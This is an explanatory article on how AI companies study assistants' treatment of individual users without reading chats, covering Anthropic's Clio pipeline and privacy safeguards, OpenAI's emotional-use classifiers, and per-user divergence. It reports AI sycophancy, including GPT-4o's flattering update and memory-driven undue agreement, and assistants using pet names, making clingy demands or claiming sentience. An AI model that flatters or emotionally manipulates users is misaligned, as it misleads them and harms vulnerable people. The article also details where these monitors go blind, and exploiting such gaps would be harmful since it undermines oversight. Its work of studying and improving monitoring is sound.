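# Studying how AI assistants treat individual users without reading their chats

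## Why companies analyze chats in aggregate, and what they might miss about individual users

People use AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to get answers, write text and code, and talk about their private lives. The companies keep records of these conversations and study them, partly to learn what people use the assistants for and how the assistants behave outside the laboratory. Much of this work is now aggregate analysis, in which software labels, counts and summarizes the chats, and the staff who read the results see only totals and descriptions of groups. Anthropic's tool for this is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced in *Clio* (2024).

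Aggregate statistics describe the average conversation, but even someone who uses an assistant every day may never have an average conversation, because the assistant's behavior depends on that person's settings, history and habits. If an assistant corrects most people's mistakes but never corrects those of a few users, its overall correction rate will still look respectable, and those users will have no way of knowing that their mistakes are going uncorrected.

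### How one assistant comes to behave differently with different people

Users of the same model talk to the same trained network, but the text it receives varies. Each reply depends on all of that text, which consists of the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the new message, and whatever the product adds about the user.

Memory is the feature that carries facts about a user, or that user's past conversations, into their later chats. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, it can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Users write custom instructions to tell ChatGPT what it should know and how it should respond. They can also view a summary of what the system remembers, but OpenAI warns that the summary may be incomplete and that the sources listed under a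 reply may not include everything that shaped it.

The best evidence that such additions change behavior concerns sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement, validation or praise. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks and collected about 90 messages from each. They then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and counted the replies that did not hint that the writer was at fault. Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such replies 30% of the time. Adding a memory profile drawn from a student's chats raised that rate by an estimated 45 percentage points. The rise was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Some of the effect did not depend on information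 about the user, since Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable by 15 points when the researchers filled its context with machine-written conversations that contained no user details.

A Meta study more cleanly separated the effect of who the user is from the effect of adding text to the conversation. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,298 test messages, each meant to draw undue agreement from a model talking to a particular invented persona, and ran them on 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching persona just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. A profile of somebody else changed little, which suggests that the models were responding to who the user appeared to be. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and it was smaller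 when a long stretch of other conversation separated the profile from the message. Because the personas are synthetic and the messages provocative, the figures measure how sensitive the models are and can't show how often real users receive undue agreement.

Memory can affect more than whether an assistant agrees with a user. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of 18 models with long-term memory, also covers memories that leak into unrelated tasks.

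OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT may point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safety training should have prevented.

The topic of a conversation can also affect how closely a model keeps to its usual helpful character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked this in simulated conversations with three open-weight models, using a direction in each model's internal activity. The models stayed close to that character when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message predicted a model's position on this scale much better than it predicted how far the model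 had moved since its previous reply, which suggests that its position depends heavily on what the user has just written.

### Per-user divergence

The same assistant will behave differently with a programmer than with a person in mourning, and much of the difference may come from what they ask of it. The subject here is per-user divergence, which means lasting differences in how the same assistant behaves with different users, beyond what their requests explain.

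"Lasting" excludes a single conversation that goes wrong, unless memory carries the change into later ones. The condition about requests excludes the programmer and the mourner, along with much of what custom instructions do. If someone asks for curt replies and gets them, the request explains the curtness. But if the same person's instructions also mention that they work as a nurse, and the assistant then lets medical errors pass that it would correct for anyone else, that would count, because the person didn't ask for it.

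Researchers can hold the request constant by replaying it. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took opening messages from ChatGPT conversations and generated replies under different stored user names, such as Mary in one run and John in another. Replies vary by chance even when the name stays the same, so the OpenAI team counted the pairs whose difference fitted a harmful stereotype and subtracted those whose difference went against one. Using a language model as the judge, they found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs over random English prompts, but the average for an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was above 2% when users asked for a story.

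Replay works only for the first message, because a user who had received a different first reply might have written something else next. It therefore can't measure what builds up between one person and an assistant over weeks. A first name is also a very small part of what a memory feature may hold.

### Why companies want evidence from real use

Laboratory tests cover only what their designers thought of, and outsiders cannot test every feature that users have. Companies do not offer their memory features through the interface that researchers use, so Jain and colleagues had to build their own memory profiles.

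On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its tests before release had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. The problem became clear after two days of real use, and the company began to withdraw the update on April 28. It also reported that memory had made the flattery worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad increase. That lack of evidence could mean that memory matters little, or that it matters a great deal for a small number of people.

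Reading users' conversations is an obvious but poor way to study how an assistant treats them. People tell assistants things they would not show a stranger. Fortune (2025) reported on interviews with four contract workers who had seen users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses while reviewing chats with Meta's AI. There are also too many messages for people to read; Tamkin and colleagues mention millions a day. Rare behavior is especially hard to find this way. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a reviewer who picked messages at random would read about 10,000 for each one that showed such signs.

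Reading chats may also harm the people who do it. According to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, moderators who check reported posts on online platforms often have 10 to 30 seconds per decision and may make thousands in a shift. Most of the evidence on secondary trauma, depression and anxiety comes from police officers, social workers and people in similar professions. Reading chat logs is probably milder than watching violent video, but reviewers who look for users in distress will read distressing chats all day.

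Companies still read some chats. OpenAI sends a small team of reviewers the conversations in which users seem to plan harm to others. To study how the assistant behaves in general, companies usually use automated labels and summaries instead of reading chats.

### Classifiers, clusters and links between chats

A classifier is a model that gives a conversation or message a label from a fixed set. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used 25 classifiers to study emotional engagement with the chatbot. One prompts a language model to answer yes, no or unsure to whether the assistant's message contains a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie". Some classifiers label the user's messages and others label the assistant's. Researchers need this separation to study how an assistant treats different users, because a count of affectionate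 conversations doesn't show whether the user or the assistant was affectionate.

When a behavior is rare, a classifier's false alarms can far outnumber the real cases it finds. If only one of 10,000 messages is a real case and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise about 100 false alarms.

Clustering can find patterns that nobody thought to look for, while classifiers detect only what someone has chosen in advance. A program first converts a short description of each conversation into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. Clio then uses a method called k-means, which places a chosen number of center points among these lists and assigns each conversation to the nearest center. It moves each center to the middle of its group, reassigns the conversations, and repeats until the groups stop changing. A language model then writes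 a title and a short summary of each group for the analyst to read.

Even a summary can give somebody away. Re-identification means working out which real person a supposedly anonymous record or summary is about. A cluster about gardening advice is harmless. A summary that mentions a beekeeper in a particular village who is suing the parish council contains no name, and any neighbor could supply one. Tamkin and colleagues accordingly treat as private whatever could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15. One defense is a minimum group size, the number of accounts or conversations below which the tool withholds a cluster or a count. (Some newer tools add differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a published result.)

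A minimum group size protects the privacy of a user with an unusual occupation, such as a beekeeper. It also hides behavior that occurs with only one user. If an assistant starts behaving strangely with one person, all the evidence is in that person's account, which the threshold is designed to exclude.

Analyses also differ in whether they track which conversations came from the same user. Linked analysis does this, while unlinked analysis treats each conversation alone. Phang and colleagues linked their labels to ChatGPT's internal user identifiers so that they could follow people over time. No one read the chats, and the study stored only the labels. Linking therefore doesn't require a human reader, but it does create a new history of labels for each account.

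### Two worlds with the same count

Analysis that doesn't link conversations from the same user can't show whether a behavior is spread across all users or concentrated on a few. Suppose an assistant has a million users who each have 100 conversations. In world A, it flatters every user in 1% of their conversations. In world B, it flatters 1% of users, or 10,000 people, in every conversation, and no one else. In both worlds, a million of the 100 million conversations contain flattery, so the overall rate is 1%.

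If an analyst picks 10,000 users at random and draws one conversation from each, they should expect about 100 flattering conversations in both worlds. Each draw has a 1% chance of being flattering, in world A because one in 100 of each user's chats is flattering, and in world B because one in 100 users gets flattery in every chat. A perfect classifier or a sample ten times larger wouldn't help the analyst tell the two worlds apart. Drawing a second conversation from each user would help, because in world B every user whose first conversation was flattering would have a flattering second one too.

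The two worlds are very different for users. In World A the assistant has a mild, occasional fault, while in World B there are 10,000 people whose assistant has never told them they were wrong.

Companies sometimes report both the share of users and the share of messages that show a pattern. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If those users wrote as much as everyone else, roughly one in five of their messages would show signs of attachment. They probably wrote more, which would make the fraction lower. The message count alone could not have shown that the signs were concentrated among so few users, and counting users requires knowing which messages came from the same person. Both figures describe signs of attachment in users, but neither measures whether the assistant treated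 those users differently.

Linked data would not settle the matter by itself either. World B might arise because memory has made the assistant flatter 10,000 people, or because 10,000 people ask every day for praise of their poems. To tell these apart, an analyst has to compare users who asked for similar things, which requires knowing more about what each user asked, over a longer time. That knowledge also makes users easier to identify. Two questions therefore apply to every study of this kind: how much per-user divergence can its analysts see, and how much privacy do users give up to make that possible?

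## Clio: how Anthropic summarizes conversations that nobody reads

Clio uses language models to read users' chats so that Anthropic's staff don't have to. Tamkin and colleagues compare the result to Google Trends, which shows what people search for but not who searched. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) uses the tool's newer name, Anthropic Insights.

In an invented example, a woman who keeps bees in a small village asks Claude to improve a letter to her parish council, which wants her hives moved. She names the village and the council's clerk, and argues that an old bylaw protects her bees. The argument is weak, but Claude calls it compelling and polishes the letter. Any neighbor who read the conversation could tell who wrote it, and Anthropic designed Clio to remove such private details. A researcher might still want to know that Claude praised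 a weak argument. Whether Clio's summary mentions the praise depends on the questions the analyst chooses.

### From a transcript to a point on a map

Clio puts the transcript into a standard format and passes it to a small, cheap language model, which in 2024 was Claude 3 Haiku. The model answers questions about the conversation, which Anthropic calls facets. For the facet about the user's overall request, Anthropic instructs the model to answer in at most two sentences and to leave out names, places, contact details and all other proper nouns. Anthropic also writes the opening words of the reply, which describe the answer as privacy-preserving, and the model continues from there.

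For the beekeeper, the answer might be that the user wanted help with a letter disputing a local authority's order to move beehives. This leaves out the village, the clerk and Claude's praise, the last because the question was only about what the user wanted. An analyst studying flattery would have to add a facet for it, such as whether the assistant praised a weak argument. Facets can also have fixed or numerical answers, such as the language of the conversation or a rating from 1 to 5 of how harmful it looks, and an ordinary program can count the turns. An analyst can also narrow the sample beforehand with a yes-or-no question, as Anthropic did before the 2024 US elections, when it kept only conversations related to American politics.

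Products often add their own material to a conversation, such as standing instructions or web search results. Clio gives such material "special handling", which the paper does not explain. This matters for studying memory because if the summarizing model isn't given what Claude had stored about the beekeeper, its summary cannot show that the stored information shaped the reply.

Clio next converts each written answer into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. These numbers work as coordinates, just as two numbers can give the position of a dot on a sheet of paper. Answers with similar meanings get nearby positions, so the beekeeper's request lands near one about a refused planning application, even if the two share few words.

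K-means then sorts the dots into groups. It looks for k centers that minimize the sum of ‖x − c(x)‖² over all conversations, where x is a conversation's embedding and c(x) is the center nearest to it. Every dot has a nearest center, so every conversation joins a group, however odd it is. If no cluster covers beekeepers in dispute with councils, the letter joins a broader one about complaints to local authorities.

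Tamkin and colleagues found that k-means worked surprisingly well, although conversations vary continuously rather than falling into separate clumps, so the borders between clusters are partly arbitrary. Each conversation also gets only one cluster, even if the beekeeper went on to ask for a mead recipe. About 10% of conversations on Claude.ai span several topics, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

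Anthropic adjusts k to the sample size, and k can reach many thousands. The company keeps the exact values secret because people running a network of fake accounts could use them to work out how much activity they could generate without it showing up as a separate cluster. *Urania* (2025), which includes a simplified reconstruction of Clio, sets k so that clusters average about 150 conversations.

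A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 2024 version of Clio, names each cluster. It receives 50 randomly chosen answers from inside the cluster and the 50 outside answers closest to the cluster's center. The outside answers help it identify what sets the cluster apart. It then writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words, perhaps "Write letters disputing decisions by local authorities".

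Anthropic asks for a title that reflects most of the answers, not just one or two. This keeps titles accurate but hides uncommon answers. Suppose the facet is about Claude's behavior, and Claude does something strange in 10 of a cluster's 1,000 conversations. There is about a 40% chance that at least one of those 10 will be among the 50 answers given to the naming model. Even if one is, the model should leave it out of the title.

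A large run produces too many clusters for an analyst to read, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the cluster titles and descriptions and divides them into neighborhoods of about 40 clusters. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighborhood, merges near-duplicates across neighborhoods, assigns every cluster to the best category, and renames each category to fit the clusters assigned to it. The process repeats until only a few categories remain at the top. The number of clusters shrinks by roughly the same factor at each level, (n_top/n_base)^(1/(L−1)) for a hierarchy of L levels. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 categories at the top and three levels, the factor is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the middle level has about 100 categories.

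Categories at higher levels of Clio's hierarchy are less detailed. Tamkin and colleagues give examples from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In one, a player of a Roblox game asks why their crew would want to play ranked matches when the top crews are online. Clio places this under advice on competitive gaming at the lowest level and under "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment" at the highest.

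Analysts can browse the hierarchy as a tree or as a map. To draw the map, another program reduces the 768 numbers to two coordinates. Analysts can color the map by any other facet, for example to see where Claude refuses most often. The beekeeper's conversation counts toward the size of one dot. It also affects that dot's color if the analysts included a flattery facet and color the map by it.

### Four layers of privacy protection

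The first of four safeguards is an instruction to leave out private details when summarizing a conversation. It mainly keeps out obvious identifiers, and a summary without names can still reveal who somebody is.

Minimum group sizes address this by requiring each cluster to contain enough conversations and enough different accounts. If the beekeeper had written to her council 300 times, her letters might form a cluster with enough conversations, but Clio would discard it because they all came from one account. Anthropic does not publish its minimums. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a cluster that is too small. The minimums apply to clusters, not single conversations, so a lone unusual chat usually stays in the data and is counted in a larger group whose title does not describe it.

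Anthropic also tells the model that writes the cluster descriptions to omit private information. This model receives only summaries of the chats. Tamkin and colleagues print part of the prompt for this step, and that part contains no such instruction.

Finally, a model audits every title and description and removes clusters that reveal too much. It grades them on this scale, on which 3 or above is acceptable:

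| Score | Whom the text could identify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person or a small group | A request for advice on an uploaded résumé |
| 2 | A particular organization or community | A jingle for a startup, with its name |
| 3 | A few thousand people | An invitation to family to visit Springfield, Ohio |
| 4 | Somebody, but only with a lot of extra context | Recipes for the regulars of a beachside coffee shop |
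| 5 | Nobody | The difference between lists and sets in the Python language |

The scale measures how identifiable people are, not how sensitive the subject is. In the auditor's instructions, an example discussing someone's severe suicidal thoughts gets a 5 because nothing in it points to a particular person. Questions about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris also get a 5. This is sensible for a tool meant to let researchers study difficult subjects, but a user who hears that Clio removes private information may expect it to protect more than people's identities.

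### Why Anthropic relied on tests instead of guarantees

Privacy researchers have stricter methods than instructing a model to leave out private details. One is k-anonymity, which requires every record in a published table to share its identifying details, such as age and postcode, with at least k − 1 other records. Differential privacy is stricter still, and usually works by adding random noise to the published result.

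Tamkin and colleagues decided against both because Clio's output is text, to which such guarantees are hard to apply. A table has columns, and its publisher can decide which of them might identify someone. In a free description, any phrase might. Noise has a similar problem. If a cluster contains 312 conversations, Anthropic could publish 309 or 316 and leave readers unsure whether any particular conversation was among them. There is no equally simple way to blur a sentence, and one strange conversation among the 50 that the naming model sees could change what it writes. (The main subject of *Urania* is a method for producing summaries that do carry a differential privacy guarantee.)

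Anthropic therefore combined several imperfect safeguards and measured how much private information got past them. Safeguards protect more in combination when they fail on different cases. Two that each miss 10% of private details will together let through 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same details. Claude models do the summarizing, naming and auditing, so some overlap is likely, and the Clio paper acknowledges that failures may be correlated across stages. The account minimum is least exposed to this problem because it relies on counting rather than a model's judgment.

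Anthropic's 2024 tests also covered less than a differential privacy guarantee would. They measured leaks from ordinary conversations, not ones written to defeat the system, while a differential privacy guarantee holds against any reader, including one who planted conversations in the data.

### Does Clio describe conversations correctly?

The main accuracy test used conversations that Anthropic had generated, so it already knew their topics. The researchers wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning or theological questions. A version of Claude then invented narrower topics within each category and wrote opening messages in varying lengths, tones and languages. Claude continued the conversations as if with a real user. This produced 19,476 transcripts, spread evenly over 15 languages.

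Clio summarized and clustered the transcripts without knowing the categories. The researchers then gave it the list of 20 categories and had it assign each cluster to the best match. It put 94% of the transcripts in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. In a parallel test with 19,488 transcripts about harmful subjects, in 18 categories, accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to overlapping categories and part to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which affected both Clio and the quality of the test transcripts.

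These results are good, given that a mistake in summarizing or clustering would carry through to the end. But the test was easier than real use in two ways. Claude wrote the transcripts it then summarized, each on a topic chosen in advance, whereas real users change topics. The researchers also gave Clio the correct list of categories for the final step. When they let Clio create its own categories, the results were mostly sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics in a category that combined explaining complex topics with fixing technology problems.

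Anthropic also checked individual steps by hand, which meant that people did read some chats. Reviewers compared Claude's summaries with 200 real conversations, stripped of account information. Half were chosen at random, and half had been flagged by Anthropic's safety systems. The summaries were accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones. Most failures involved long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. In a separate check of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their assigned cluster.

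All of this is evidence that Clio can identify what a conversation is about. A study of how Claude treats people needs to determine reliably whether, for example, Claude flattered the beekeeper. That is harder, because the model has to judge how good her argument was. The closest test of this in 2024 was the harmfulness rating. Claude's scores for the same 200 conversations agreed well with those of human reviewers (a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean the same ordering). Anthropic now warns against citing the published accuracy figures for facets that judge the model's behavior or the user's emotions.

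### How much private information gets through

To test privacy, the automated auditor graded the same sample at successive stages. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, meaning they could identify a person, a small group or an organization. The share fell to about 1.5% among the summaries of single conversations. Nearly all of the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

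The 1.5% would amount to 15,000 summaries in a run over a million conversations. Analysts don't see these summaries, which stay in a restricted environment that only a few authorized employees can enter. Combining single summaries into groups protects the beekeeper's privacy from everyone else at Anthropic.

The absence of any bad cluster descriptions is less conclusive than it sounds, because there may have been few descriptions to check. The paper's text gives the sample as 5,000 conversations, but its list of runs gives 25,000 for the privacy test. Its cost estimate is based on 100 conversations per cluster. At that size, 5,000 conversations would make only 50 clusters, and finding no leaks among 50 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6% (at the 95% confidence level). With 25,000 conversations, or 250 clusters, the limit would be a little over 1%. A run over a million conversations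 would have 10,000 clusters, so even a 1% rate would mean 100 descriptions containing private information.

The result also depends on the auditor's accuracy. To test it, the researchers collected 607 harmless cluster descriptions and made 630 bad ones by inserting fictional private details into harmless text. The auditor sorted 98% of these correctly, so it should be good at spotting an inserted name or address. The test shows less about whether it would detect a combination of ordinary details that fits only one person. Clio uses the same auditor to remove bad clusters, so any kind of leak it misses would reach analysts and be left out of the measured leak rate.

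### What a run costs

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analyzing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. They assume that each conversation averages 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), with another 300 for the instructions and 100 for the summary. At the prices of the time, the small model's 130 million tokens of input cost $32.50 and its 10 million tokens of output cost $12.50. Naming the clusters with the larger model adds $3.75, and building the hierarchy adds six cents.

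Reading the conversations accounts for $45, or 92% of the total. The estimate seems to cover one open-ended facet, and asking a second question in a separate pass would cost roughly another $45. Cost therefore does not keep companies from asking detailed questions about how their assistants treat people. By comparison, a person who spent one minute on each conversation would need almost 1,700 hours to read them all.

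### What Clio keeps and loses about users

Clio works on samples, and the way Tamkin and colleagues drew them determines how much each user counts. For their overview of Claude's uses, they picked a million conversations at random from eight days in October 2024, leaving out business customers. Long and short conversations were equally likely to be picked. To compare languages, they instead sampled Claude's replies, kept only the latest sampled reply in each conversation, and gave Clio the conversation up to that reply. As long as the sample is a small fraction of all replies, this method makes a conversation with 20 replies about 20 times as likely to be included as one with a single reply.

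Neither method has a step that deals with users. The researchers remove duplicates by conversation, not by account, so a person with 50 conversations that week had 50 chances to enter the sample, and each conversation sampled was a separate item. Heavy users therefore count for more than occasional ones in every percentage. Tamkin and colleagues report that web and mobile app development made up over 10% of the sampled conversations, but the share of people who use Claude for this could be quite different.

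This is unlinked analysis with one exception. Clio needs to match each conversation to its account to check whether a cluster includes the minimum number of accounts, but it uses the match for nothing else. According to Anthropic, the output consists of descriptions, tallies and conversation counts. An analyst therefore couldn't distinguish the two imagined worlds with the same overall rate of flattery, since in both the flattery reaches thousands of accounts and would easily pass the minimum.

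Publishing the number of accounts in each cluster, alongside the number of conversations, would help show whether a behavior is spread across many users or concentrated on a few. Suppose that a million users had 100 conversations each, and that Clio sampled one conversation in 100 and detected flattery perfectly. If the assistant flattered every user once, the sample would contain about 10,000 flattering conversations from about 10,000 accounts. If it instead flattered the same 10,000 users in every conversation, the sample would still contain about 10,000 flattering conversations, but from only about 6,300 accounts, because many of those users would appear more than once and others not at all. The account count would distinguish these cases without revealing any user's history. It would not explain why the assistant flattered those users, and a sparse sample could easily miss smaller differences.

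Clio is better suited to comparing kinds of conversations. An analyst can check whether Claude flatters people more in chats about poetry than in chats about code, or in Spanish more than in Japanese. Any study of how Claude treats different users has to account for what they ask for, and these comparisons partly do. But an analyst cannot use them to follow the beekeeper from her first letter to her tenth and see whether Claude has stopped correcting her. Each study also draws a new sample from its own period, so she would probably not appear in the next one. According to the Clio paper, the tool is not useful for finding rare behavior and cannot prove that a behavior is absent.

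Some of these limits are choices about what the tool should do, and Anthropic has changed such choices before. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues listed the lack of geographic analysis among Clio's protections against misuse. In 2025, Appel, McCrory and colleagues broke down Claude use by US state and across more than 150 countries in *Anthropic Economic Index report*, using what they describe as a privacy-preserving analysis.

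Connecting conversations to accounts is also technically possible. In its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic promises that research with Clio never analyzes a specific individual's behavior, but it also mentions a separate safety version whose results can be traced to accounts. Research has since moved closer to individual users. For its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Anthropic linked survey answers to data on Claude use through its privacy-preserving system. People who used Claude in the most automated way expected AI to take over more of their tasks in the next year and were the most optimistic about what that would mean for their work.

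## OpenAI's studies of emotional use: following the same users over time

Clio matches conversations to accounts only to check that a cluster covers enough people. OpenAI has also used this kind of matching to follow the same users over time. In research it published with the MIT Media Lab in March 2025, Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice feature for three months. They recorded how often each person's conversations contained affective cues, which are signs of emotional engagement such as a pet name or a plea for support. According to a New York Times article on the MIT Media Lab website, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before.

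Linked data alone cannot explain why users differ, so the two organizations also ran a randomized trial.

### Twenty-five classifiers in two tiers

Five broad classifiers label a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence on the chatbot. Another twenty are narrower, and Phang and colleagues divided them by speaker. Twelve concern the user's messages, such as whether the user seeks support, shares personal problems or shows distress when the chatbot is unavailable. Six concern the assistant's messages, such as whether it uses a pet name, makes clingy demands or claims to be sentient. The last two concern exchanges between the user and the assistant, such as whether they settle on a relationship title like boyfriend or wife.

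The classifiers' results depend heavily on how their prompts are worded. The classifier for an assistant's expressions of desire counts pleading with the user to keep talking, but not wishing the user a nice day. All the prompts tell the labeling model to disregard fiction, so a novelist's request for a love scene isn't counted as a sign of love for ChatGPT.

A narrow classifier runs only if at least one of its associated broad classifiers returns a positive. Otherwise the software records a "no" without checking. This saves a lot of computation, because most conversations contain little emotion, but it can miss emotional behavior that comes from the assistant alone. If ChatGPT started calling an accountant "sweetie" during spreadsheet work, the broad classifiers would probably find no loneliness or dependence, so the pet-name classifier would not run.

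The same rule can make groups look different even when the assistant treats them alike. Suppose ChatGPT used pet names in 1% of every user's conversations, whatever the subject. If 20% of heavy users' conversations passed the first tier but 10% of other users' did, the study would record pet names in 0.2% of heavy users' conversations and 0.1% of other users'. OpenAI later wrote 53 classifiers that don't use the first tier, but ran them only on data from the trial.

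Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples but reported no error rates. They treat the labels as descriptive statistics about patterns of use, not as precise accounts of individual conversations.

Long conversations cause a further problem. In the trial, the researchers labeled messages one at a time and counted a conversation as positive if any message in it was. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, a conversation of 10 messages has about a 10% chance of a false positive, and one of 100 messages has a 63% chance. The paper offers a correction that replaces the yes or no with a score:

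1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here N is the number of messages checked, m is the number flagged, K is the number of messages in a standard conversation, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score is the chance that K messages picked at random would include at least one flagged message. If K is 10, one flagged message among 40 gives a score of 0.25. This correction left the pattern across light and heavy users in the trial much the same, although the heaviest users' scores fell relative to the others'.

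For the platform data, the labeling model read each whole conversation in a single pass. This takes less compute, but the model has to keep track of which speaker said what on its own.

### Keeping the labels and discarding the text

The platform analysis covered over 3 million conversations and produced roughly 36 million labels, or about 12 per conversation. That is fewer than half of the 25 classifiers, as one would expect if the first tier screened many of them out. OpenAI's copy of the joint announcement, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), and the MIT Media Lab's copy both give a total of nearly 40 million "interactions". Neither defines the term, but the figure is much closer to the number of labels than to the number of conversations.

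OpenAI kept only the labels, tied to its internal user identifiers. If the beekeeper from the Clio example had been in the study, the company would have stored something like a user number, a date, a "yes" for seeking support and a "no" for pet names, but nothing about her village, her hives or the parish council.

According to an appendix to the paper, the researchers chose the heavy users by daily message counts alone. They used the identifier to match heavy users' survey answers to their labels, but not to bring in any other information about the users. They analyzed the comparison group's survey answers only in aggregate. The language label restricted the study to English, and no other label affected who was included. OpenAI describes all this as consistent with its user data policy, whereas participants in the trial gave explicit consent to the analysis of their individual data.

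The privacy risks differ from Clio's. OpenAI's labels contain no text that might identify someone, so nobody could recognize the beekeeper from them without also knowing which account the identifier belonged to. But an employee with access to both the labels and that information could look up whether a particular person had seemed lonely in November, which Clio's output would not reveal. The appendix mentions no minimum group size. The paper prints three example graphs that each trace a single user's daily rate of pet names, though readers can't tell whose they are.

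### Heavy voice users and everyone else

Phang and colleagues added users to the heavy-user group if they ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on any given day, and kept them in it for the rest of the study. The comparison group was a random sample of people who used the same voice feature.

Heavy users' conversations triggered every classifier more often, and for some classifiers the rate was more than double. The paper names three of these, which detect pet names, expressions of desire and demands in ChatGPT's messages. ChatGPT's messages therefore differed between the groups, but this does not establish per-user divergence, because some heavy users may have asked for the pet names. The first tier probably also widened the gap by letting more of the heavy users' conversations through.

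To compare the heavy users with one another, the researchers kept the roughly 6,000 who had more than 80% of their conversations in English. For each person and each classifier, they calculated the share of conversations that the classifier flagged, and ranked the users from lowest to highest. On most classifiers, most users scored close to zero, often below 1%. Rates were substantial only in the top tenth, and for a few people they passed 50%.

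A few users therefore seem to account for most emotional use, rather than everyone doing a little of it.

These rankings have limitations. The researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the people at the top for pet names may not be those at the top for seeking support. The rates count conversations that contain a cue, and a long conversation is more likely to contain one, so someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours in one sitting could get a high rate from a few remarks. The rankings also cover only unusually heavy users of one feature, so their top tenth is a much smaller fraction of all ChatGPT users.

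Custom instructions might explain the top tenth, since users can ask in them for an affectionate companion. Phang and colleagues compared the rankings of users with and without custom instructions and found no meaningful difference, so merely having instructions does not seem to go with more emotional conversations. But the comparison is a weak test of what particular instructions do, because it did not account for their content. If most people use the feature to ask for short answers or metric units, a few who ask for an affectionate companion would hardly change the curve. The voice feature also supported memory, but the paper reports no such comparison for it.

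The researchers also had survey answers to compare with the labels. The survey had 11 questions and appeared in a pop-up on the ChatGPT website. Of the 4,076 people who responded, 1,743 were heavy users. On average, heavy users and the other respondents answered similarly. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did.

The researchers could compare survey answers with classifier labels for about 400 people. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, as well as narrower ones, including those for users seeking support and the assistant expressing affection. This is reassuring because it shows that the labels at least correspond to something users themselves report. But these people chose to fill in a survey on the website, while the voice feature was at first available only on phones,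 so they may not be typical even of heavy users.

### Whether individual users change

To see whether emotional use grows, Phang and colleagues calculated the fraction of each user's conversations that triggered a given classifier each day. They fitted a straight line to each user's daily fractions. A slope of 0.005 would mean a rise of half a percentage point a day, or 45 points over 90 days. They included only users who had been active on at least 14 days, roughly half of the group.

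Most users' rates of emotional use stayed flat or fell over time. Rates rose for a small number of users, who would be the ones to worry about if an assistant gradually drew people into dependence. The researchers could not tell why these rates rose. The cause might have been a change in the model's behavior or an event in the user's life, such as a divorce.

Some of the rising slopes may be due to chance. If a user had two conversations a day for 14 days, each with an unchanging 20% probability of containing a cue, the fitted change from the first day to the last would have a standard error of about 24 percentage points. Among thousands of such users, many would appear to change quickly in one direction or the other. Users with more conversations would have more reliable slopes, but the paper does not report how wide a spread chance alone would produce.

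The way people entered the study could also bias the slopes downward. Each person joined on a day of exceptionally heavy use, and if such days also tend to be emotional, a return to normal would look like a decline. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they observed people only after their use was already heavy. The study would have missed any growth in attachment before then.

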